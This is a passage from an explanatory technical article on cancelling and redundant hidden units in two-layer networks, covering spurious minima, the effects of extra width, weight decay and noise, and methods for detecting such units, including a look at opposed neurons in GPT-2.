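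If four units then settled on the four sides and kept independent random orientations, all 16 combinations would be equally likely. One is the outward-facing fit, three are perfect fits with cancellation, and the other 12 would need further changes to fit perfectly. These odds are only a baseline, because the first unit to grow changes the residual and can make one orientation more likely than the other for the remaining units. Training many four-unit networks from small random weights and counting their final orientations would show how much the later stages shift the odds.

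## Do wider networks, biases and weight penalties remove these points?

No single remedy removes every kind of cancelling or stalled arrangement. Extra units mainly help with spurious minima, while a weight penalty acts on units that cancel exactly. Biases and gradient noise break up only some groups of units.

### Adding a few units

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) measured how much a little extra width helps. Their target is a sum of k ReLU units whose input weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The network is a sum of n ReLU units without biases, and the inputs are standard normal. Every output weight equals 1, so zero-type pairs and channels to infinity cannot occur, because they need output weights of opposite sign.

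They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each combination of k and n up to 20.

| Surplus units (n − k) | Target sizes k with a proven spurious minimum | Runs that ended at one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 20 | Many, and more as the network grew |
| 1 | 8 and 10 to 19 | Far fewer |
| 2 or more | None | None |

Safran and Shamir proved that these minima exist using end points where the gradient was almost zero and the loss and every Hessian eigenvalue were clearly positive. They then used a Taylor expansion, computed with guaranteed precision, to show that a true local minimum lies within 0.000002 of each end point. Such minima exist for nearly all random targets of these sizes when there are many inputs, because random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular.

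The lack of failures with two surplus units is weaker evidence, because a failure rate of up to about 0.3% for each size could still produce no failures in 1,000 runs. Safran and Shamir also warn that larger networks might have such minima.

Arjevani and Field, in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), proved that adding surplus units turns some of these minima into saddles. They used the same kind of target, with d inputs and d target units, and followed the families of symmetric minima described earlier, in which some units point roughly opposite to their target units.

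| Units reversed | Surplus units needed to turn the minima into saddles |
|---|---|
| All, with full symmetry | 1 |
| At least d − 1, with one unit set apart | 2 |
| One | 2 |
| Two or more, with the rest aligned | Two may not be enough |

The family with one reversed unit fits the experiments closely. Its points are minima when d is at least 6 without surplus units, and at least 8 with one surplus unit. These are also the smallest sizes in Safran and Shamir's proofs.

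For large d, the lowest curvature of the family's Hessian in the directions that eventually become unstable is about 0.091 without surplus units and 0.023 with one. With two it is −0.12 or lower, so moving along those directions can reduce the loss. The loss at the points themselves is roughly proportional to 1/d and hardly changes as surplus units are added. The paper gives the coefficients of 1/d as 2.97, 2.67 and 2.67 for zero, one and two surplus units, but its formula for the first, 1/2 − 2/π², equals 0.297, so all three are probably ten times too large.

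Gradient flow can be slow to escape these points. With one surplus unit, the most negative eigenvalue in the fully reversed family tends to about −0.0075 as d grows. At that value, a small deviation takes about 300 units of time to grow tenfold. In the one-unit family with two surplus units, it takes at most 19.

Extra width also changes the global minima. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that the loss is strongly convex around the global minima when n = k, but not even locally convex once there is any surplus unit. For example, if the target's units have input weights v₁ and v₂, a third unit can take over a small fraction of either one, and both choices fit perfectly. Halfway between these two solutions, the third unit points along v₁ + v₂ and bends the function in the wrong place. The loss is therefore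 positive between two points where it is zero, so it cannot be convex there.

### Why slight and large surplus differ

Şimşek and colleagues counted the flat subspaces that surplus units create in networks with smooth activation functions. Suppose a perfect fit needs r* units and is unique up to reordering. In a network with m units, each way of assigning the units to duplicate and zero-type groups gives one subspace of global minima. A stationary point of a narrower network with r units also produces subspaces of stationary points, one for each way of making all m units copies of the r units. The numbers are

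G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m, for i from 1 to r,

for the stationary subspaces and

T(r*, m) = Σ C(m, u) G(r*, m − u) B_u, for u from 0 to m − r*,

for the global minima. Here C(m, u) is the number of ways to choose u units from m, and B_u is the number of ways to divide u units into groups: 1, 1, 2, 5 and 15 for u from 0 to 4.

Zero-type groups increase T but not G, because in an imperfect network they are usually stationary only if they copy an existing unit, and G already includes that case. The formulas give these values for a target with four units:

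| Width m | Subspaces from one three-unit stationary point | Subspaces of global minima | Share of the global subspaces with zero-type units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 360 | 33% |
| 8 | 5,796 | 287,784 | 86% |
| 10 | 55,980 | 20,479,560 | 96% |

At width 5, every zero-type unit is dead, because a cancelling pair needs two surplus units and the network has only one. As the width grows, zero-type groups account for most of the increase in the number of global-minimum subspaces.

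For larger targets with few surplus units, the stationary subspaces outnumber the subspaces of global minima. With 30 target units and one surplus unit, a single stationary point of the 29-unit network gives 6.6 times as many subspaces as the global minima do. For a large target of r* units and h surplus units, this ratio is about r*/(2(h + 1)). If the target stays fixed and the network keeps growing, the subspaces of global minima eventually outnumber the stationary ones.

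These counts do not measure how likely training is to end in each subspace. At width 5, one three-unit stationary point gives fewer subspaces than the global minima do, yet Şimşek and colleagues' five-unit networks often failed. The three-unit network may have several stationary points, or some subspaces may attract many more starting weights than expected from their number. Extra width also does not rule out bad minima, since Petzka and Sminchisescu constructed them at every width.

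*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently wide networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the parameters with loss below any given level form a single connected set. Two reversed arrangements therefore no longer lie in separate valleys, although gradient descent may still not follow the path between them.

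### Do cancelling units improve conditioning?

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* describes how to add zero-type groups on purpose, but its optimisation theorems concern duplicates. Splitting a unit in a perfect fit into m equal copies multiplies the curvature for its output weight by m and divides the curvature for its input weights by m. Suppose these curvatures are 1 and 4 and the two kinds of weight do not interact. Two copies make both curvatures 2, which is ideal for gradient descent apart from the new flat directions. Four copies make them 4 and 1, which loses the benefit.

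At a perfect fit, adding a zero-type pair cannot lower the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, because the old Hessian remains as a block of the new one. The pair also adds curvature proportional to q² in the direction that separates its input weights, so large opposite output weights make the minimum sharper.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the factor by which one surplus unit multiplies the chance of starting within a small loss ε of a perfect fit. The bound grows with width but shrinks like ε^(1/4) as ε falls. For ten target units with output weights whose absolute values sum to 2, and with the unknown constant set to 1, the bound exceeds 1 only when ε is above about 10⁻⁸. The calculation covers networks with one input and one output and counts only duplicates. It also assumes that the original network has no flat directions, so it applies only to the first surplus unit.

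In the experiments, wider networks had lower top eigenvalues and better condition numbers, and they converged in fewer steps. The targets had 8 to 64 units, and the trained networks were up to 16 times as wide. Small convolutional networks and transformers showed similar trends. These comparisons do not separate the effects of duplicates from those of zero-type groups. In one smaller test, a ten-unit network trained to match a two-unit target ended with eight duplicates and two zero-type units. The paper describes its analysis as an existence result because it does not prove that gradient descent reaches the better-conditioned minima.

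### What a weight penalty removes

A squared weight penalty, often called weight decay, adds (μ/2) times the sum of all squared parameters to the loss, where μ sets the penalty's strength. A zero-type pair contributes nothing to the output but adds 2q² + 2‖w‖² to that sum, with the bias included in w. If the data loss has zero gradient with respect to the pair's weights, gradient flow shrinks them all in proportion to e^(−μt). At μ = 0.001, they halve about every 690 units of time.

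The penalty also shrinks the useful units, which leaves a small residual, so the gradient of the data loss on the pair is usually not zero. For a ReLU pair in which each unit's output weight has the same size as its input weight vector, let U be the utility of the more useful unit, measured for input weights of length 1. That unit's size changes at the relative rate U − μ, and its partner's at −U − μ. Both units disappear if U is less than μ, but if U is greater, the more useful unit grows and the pair becomes useful.

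A weight penalty does not remove duplicate ReLU units whose output weights q have the same sign, because every way of splitting the original unit's strength between them has the same minimum penalty. Duplicates with opposite signs have a higher minimum penalty. For example, if a useful unit has a combined strength |q|‖w‖ of 2, its lowest possible sum of squares is 4. Two copies with strengths 3 and 1 and opposite signs can compute the same function, but their sum of squares is at least 8.

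For smooth activation functions, a weak penalty also pushes duplicates along the saddle line. The two copies receive almost the same gradient from the data, so the difference between their output weights shrinks like e^(−μt). Copies that partly cancel, with output weights −a and 2a, therefore move towards an equal split and cross γ = 1 after a time of about 1.1/μ. If the point was a minimum because of partial cancellation, it then becomes a saddle and training can escape. If the stable stretch lies between γ = 0 and γ = 1, the penalty holds the network near the middle of that stretch, whereas random drift could otherwise carry it off the end.

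A penalty stops a channel to infinity at a finite size. Near the end of a channel, the gap in the loss is κε² and the output weights are about ±a/(2ε). The part of the total that depends on ε is therefore approximately

κε² + μa²/(4ε²),

which is lowest when ε⁴ = μa²/(4κ). With κ = a = 1 and μ = 0.0001, the separation parameter is ε ≈ 0.07 and the output weights are about ±7. Reducing μ by a factor of 10,000 allows output weights only ten times larger. The calculation holds the other quantities in the channel fixed, but it explains why a penalty does not make the pair disappear. The pair computes a useful derivative, so it settles at an ordinary minimum where most of its output still cancels.

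Orientation reversal does not change the size of any hidden-unit parameter. To first order in μ, a weight penalty, like the normal prior in Carroll's triangular experiment, therefore distinguishes the two arrangements only through the output bias. If the penalty leaves out the output bias, as many training programs allow, this first-order difference disappears.

### Why a prior can keep units cancelling

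A normal prior is the Bayesian counterpart of a squared penalty, but it does not make surplus units disappear. The posterior includes many points with a higher penalised loss than the minimum, and in high dimensions most of a normal distribution's probability lies far from its centre.

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, illustrate this with a linear network. Each of its M units multiplies the input by the product of two weights, and these products must sum to the target slope β. Given this constraint and a normal prior with variance τ², each weight has mean zero and a variance that approaches τ² as M grows. The covariance between the two weights of a unit is β/M. With many units, each weight therefore has almost the same distribution as under the prior, which Kobialka and colleagues call prior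 conformity.

This implies a lot of cancellation. With 100 units, a target slope of 1 and a standard normal prior, the positive products in a typical posterior sample add up to about 32 and the negative ones to about −31, because the product of two independent standard normal numbers has an average absolute value of 2/π. The minimum of the corresponding penalised loss has no negative products.

For ReLU networks, Kobialka and colleagues analysed the perfect fits with the smallest sum of squared weights. In these fits, copies of a useful unit have the same sign and share its squared length. They state that, with p inputs, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2. For two copies, this favours equal splits.

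The parameter is hard to reconcile with their definition, which restricts the posterior to a thin tube around these fits. For two copies, the fits form a quarter circle, because the lengths are proportional to √c and √(1 − c), where c is one copy's share. A uniform tube around a quarter circle gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1/2 for any number of inputs, which favours lopsided splits.

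### Why biases help a stalled pair

With a trainable bias, a unit whose output weight is not zero stalls only if E[r σ'(w·x)] is also zero. A residual that meets the conditions for the unit's other weights will usually fail this one, and gradient descent then shifts the bias. If two copies have output weights of opposite sign, their biases move in opposite directions and the units separate. Copies with equal output weights move together, so they separate only if an existing difference between them grows. Biases give that difference one more direction to grow in, which fits Martinelli and colleagues' finding that adding biases removed nearly all the stable stretches.

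Adding biases to the hidden units does not always remove these points. In Tinaz and colleagues' problem of fitting a line, two units can get stuck computing 5 ReLU(a·x) − 4 ReLU(a·x) when the target is a·x. Both units are active only where the residual r is zero, so the gradients for their biases vanish too. But the derivative of the loss with respect to the output bias is E[r], which is about 0.40 when a has length 1. The output bias therefore begins to fall, which makes the residual negative where the units are active, and their weights start to move.

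The loss can then keep falling. If both hidden biases rise together to b and the output bias adjusts, the loss drops from 0.25 to 0.17 at b = 0 and to 0.003 at b = 2. Along this route, the loss approaches zero as b goes to infinity but doesn't reach it at any finite b. Gradient descent may find a better path, because it initially moves the two hidden biases in opposite directions.

### When noise pulls units together

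Stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch of examples at each step, and *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the resulting noise can pull units towards becoming identical. Fully identical units stay identical on any sequence of batches, just as they do under gradient flow, and a ReLU or tanh unit whose weights and bias are all zero stays at zero. In a hidden layer of 100 units, any of the 100 units can get stuck at zero and any of the 4,950 pairs can get stuck as identical, so a wider layer has more of these traps.

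Noise can also attract units towards these sets. Near a set, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it, so each step approximately multiplies the distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Its average is 1, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.75, so the distance tends towards zero.

For a single direction θ, with the set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues proved that the set attracts training if

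L''(0) + ½D''(0) > 0,

where D measures the strength of the noise and is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The first term is negative at a saddle or maximum, but enough noise can outweigh it. In the earlier plateau with two erf units, for example, a difference between the units grows at a rate of about 0.066 without noise. If one ignores the other directions, noise with ½D''(0) above 0.066 would make the units converge instead.

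Chen and colleagues also found such sets in trained deep networks, where units had vanished or become redundant. They argue that this simplification can improve generalisation and helps explain why it is useful to train with a large step size for a long early period.

Gradient noise can preserve duplicate and dead units, but it breaks exact cancellation while the network still makes errors. In a zero-type pair with nonzero output weights, the two output weights differ, so a single batch usually pushes the units' input weights in opposite directions, even if the average gradient over the data is zero.

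## How often do trained networks contain cancelling units?

Exact cancellation usually breaks down while a network still makes errors, so it is best to look for it in small networks trained to an almost perfect fit. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks with ten units each to reproduce a target network with four, and all 50 reached final losses below 10⁻¹⁵.

Of the 500 units, 34 had an output weight of zero and 54 belonged to pairs that cancelled exactly, or about one pair for every two networks. The other 412 were copies of target units or members of larger zero-type groups. A perfect fit needs at least one copy of each target unit, which accounts for 200 of the 500 units. Of the 300 surplus units, 18% were in cancelling pairs and 11% had an output weight of zero.

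The earlier formula for the number of global-minimum subspaces gives a baseline for these counts. If a network were equally likely to end in any of these subspaces, 50 networks would on average contain the following numbers of units:

| Kind of unit | Observed | Expected if all subspaces were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight zero | 34 | 59 |
| In a cancelling pair | 54 | 63 |
| Copies of target units, or in larger zero-type groups | 412 | 378 |

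The number of units in cancelling pairs is close to the baseline, but there are clearly fewer dead units than expected. This is surprising because two dead units have more free dimensions than a cancelling pair, so a preference for larger sets of solutions would have produced more dead units.

These figures come from a single target with two inputs, no biases and an activation function without sign symmetries. Şimşek and colleagues computed every gradient on the full set of 1,681 inputs, so gradient noise could not separate the pairs. After ordinary training, they also ran a slower, more precise optimiser that most training runs do not use.

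### Comparing several networks

At such low losses, units are easy to classify because their weights match almost exactly. Larger networks rarely reach that precision. *Expand-and-Cluster*, the reconstruction method of Martinelli and colleagues, handles imperfect fits by comparing several networks trained on the same target:

1. Train networks of increasing width for a short time to find a width at which the loss gets close to zero.
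2. Train between 10 and 50 networks of that width from different random starts, and lower the loss as far as possible.
3. Pool the units of all these networks and cluster them by their input weights. For ReLU units, which can be rescaled freely, compare only the angles. If the activation function has a sign symmetry, first give all the vectors a standard sign.
4. Discard small clusters. In one setting, a cluster had to contain at least 16 units when there were 20 networks.
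5. Discard clusters whose members point in different directions. Constant-type units form such clusters because their input weights are all close to zero but have no common direction.
6. Replace each remaining cluster with a single unit, using the weights from the network with the lowest loss. If that network has several copies of the unit, add up their output weights. Then fine-tune the reconstructed network.

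Step 4 of *Expand-and-Cluster* removes most zero-type units because their shared input weights can take any value and so usually differ from one network to the next. The method does not check whether the outputs of these units cancel. A removed unit could instead be dead, or its fold could lie outside the range of the data. The method can therefore recover a target without showing how common cancellation is.

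The method recovered 118 of the 150 synthetic targets at four times the target's width. The targets had 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 units, and those with many units per input were the hardest to recover. For one with eight units and two inputs, the loss was still falling slowly after more than a day of training. Seven of the successful reconstructions still contained up to four surplus units, which Martinelli and colleagues identify as zero-type and constant-type units. Some surplus units therefore recur often enough to pass the filter.

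Extra width matters more than the number of attempts. For one target with four units and 16 inputs, only 2 of 1,024 networks of the target's size found a perfect fit. With the same computing budget, 72 of 128 networks eight times as wide found one.

Martinelli and colleagues also reconstructed networks with one hidden layer trained on three sets of small images. In 14 of 15 cases, the reconstruction had between 1.00 and 1.28 times as many units as the target. The exception was a ReLU network trained on colour photographs, where the ratio was 1.92. Because recovering the biases directly was unreliable, the researchers refitted them by gradient descent. They describe the method as limited to small networks, mainly because larger ones need too much computation to reach a low enough loss.

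Two worked examples from Martinelli and colleagues show units cancelling in trained networks. In a softplus network with 16 units, four units together reproduced one target unit, and the leftover linear functions cancelled. In a ReLU network with 12 units, the researchers merged and reversed units step by step until only the four target units remained, and the linear terms left by these steps added up to zero. The ReLU cancellation involved units with different input weights, so a search for zero-type pairs would miss it.

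### Testing one network

A unit in a cancelling pair looks normal by itself. Suppose two ReLU units both compute ReLU(x) on standard normal inputs and have output weights 3 and −3. Each has sizeable weights, and its activity varies from input to input. If the network fits perfectly, deleting either unit raises the loss by 2.25, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. A researcher who ranks units by weight size, or by the effect of deleting each one alone, would keep both.

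A simple test instead clusters units whose input weights and biases nearly match, then adds up the output weights in each cluster. If the sum is close to zero, the test deletes the cluster and checks that the loss hardly changes. For ReLU units, one must first scale each unit's input weights to length 1 and multiply its output weights by the original length, since otherwise the sum has no clear meaning.

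*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies a more formal version of the first two steps for tanh networks with one hidden layer. It defines the rank of a network as the smallest number of units that can compute the same function. An exact algorithm for the rank removes units with zero input weights, merges units whose input weights and biases are equal or opposite, and counts the remaining units whose output weight is not zero. For h units, this takes time proportional to h log h.

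Trained weights rarely match exactly, so Farrugia-Roberts also defines the proximate rank, the lowest rank of any network whose weights and biases are all within ε of the original ones. His algorithm for estimating it goes through the units in order. It adds a unit to an existing group if the unit's input weight and bias are within ε of those of the group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group. A group of k units can be removed if the sum of its output weights is at most kε in size. The number of groups left after these removals is an upper bound on the proximate rank.

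For example, take the network

50 tanh(1.01x) − 50 tanh(0.99x).

At ε = 0.01, both input weights can move to 1, which turns the units into an exact zero-type pair. The proximate rank is therefore 0. But the algorithm returns 2 because the input weights differ by 0.02, so it puts the units in separate groups. It finds the pair only when ε is at least 0.02.

The example also shows why the simple test needs its last step. The original network outputs 0.42 at x = 1, while the nearby zero-type pair outputs 0. When output weights are large, as they are along a channel to infinity, a tiny change in the input weights can greatly change the function.

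A low proximate rank can also depend on a spare unit that does nothing. For example, a network might consist of 0.2 tanh(0.2x) plus a unit whose weights and bias are all zero. At ε = 0.1, the first unit can become 0.1 tanh(0.1x) and the spare one −0.1 tanh(0.1x), so they cancel and the proximate rank is 0. If the spare unit instead has an input weight of 0.5, the network computes the same function, but the spare unit cannot move close enough to cancel the first, and the proximate rank is 1.

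### How hard is the general problem?

No fast algorithm is likely to find the proximate rank in every case. Farrugia-Roberts proved that the following problem is NP-complete: given a number of hidden units h, network parameters w, a radius ε > 0 and a number r, decide whether the proximate rank of w at radius ε is at most r.

A problem is NP-complete if a yes answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence, here a suitable grouping of the units, and if every other problem with this property can be quickly translated into it. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve all cases in a time that grows only as a power of their size.

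The main proof represents each unit as a point in the plane, with its input weight and bias as coordinates. Merging the units into r groups means covering the points with r squares of side 2ε. Farrugia-Roberts shows that this covering problem is NP-complete by arranging the points so that r squares suffice exactly when a given logical formula can be true.

This proof excludes cancellation by setting every output weight to 2ε, so no group of weights can sum close enough to zero. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing which units to merge. A second proof, for networks without biases, uses groups whose output weights nearly sum to zero. It starts from the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total.

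Both are worst-case results. Farrugia-Roberts points out that the proofs rely on networks balanced precisely between several simpler ones, and that trained networks may be much easier. His algorithm is useful even when it is not exact, because a low number guarantees that a simpler network exists nearby, although a high number does not rule one out.

### Opposed units in language models

The evidence for large models is thinner. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined replicas of GPT-2, an early language model, trained from five random starts. Each unit in these models has a vector of output weights. In a medium-sized replica, they found two units whose vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.886, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

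Both units affect how certain the model is about the next word. Just before predicting, the model rescales its internal vector to a standard size. One unit lengthens this vector without much changing the direct scores for different words. Rescaling then shrinks the parts that distinguish the words, so the prediction becomes less certain. The other unit has the opposite effect. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by fixing each unit's activity at different values in separate experiments. They also found an even more strongly opposed pair in a smaller replica.

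These experiments show opposite effects, but not cancellation. The units are in different layers and need not be active on the same inputs. Gurnee and colleagues did not measure whether the sum of the two contributions is small on ordinary text. Even if the contributions were equal in size, a cosine of −0.886 would leave a remainder 48% as long as either one. Such a pair could also raise the model's certainty on some inputs and lower it on others, in which case neither unit would be redundant.

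Gurnee and colleagues also found units in later layers that raise the scores of a set of words, such as years, and others that lower the scores of the same set. The units that lower the scores are more active when the next word does belong to the set. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines many imperfect signals into a better estimate. The two kinds of unit may partly offset each other, but the experiments do not show by how much.

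Gurnee and colleagues' search for duplicate units gives some indirect evidence against exact zero-type pairs. Many units responded to nearly the same inputs, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text, but when the researchers compared weights, they found very few literal duplicates. Like duplicates, zero-type units need matching input weights, so exact pairs within a layer are probably rare in these models too. This does not rule out approximate cancellation or groups that cancel without sharing input weights.

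One way to measure cancellation on real inputs is to divide the length of the units' combined contribution by the sum of the lengths of their individual contributions. The ratio is 1 if the contributions point the same way and 0 if they cancel exactly. For the two opposed GPT-2 units, it would be about 0.24 if their contributions were equally long. Large groups can also have low ratios by chance. For example, 100 equally long contributions at right angles to one another give a ratio of 0.1. A survey of a large model would therefore have to compare each group with randomly chosen groups of the same size.
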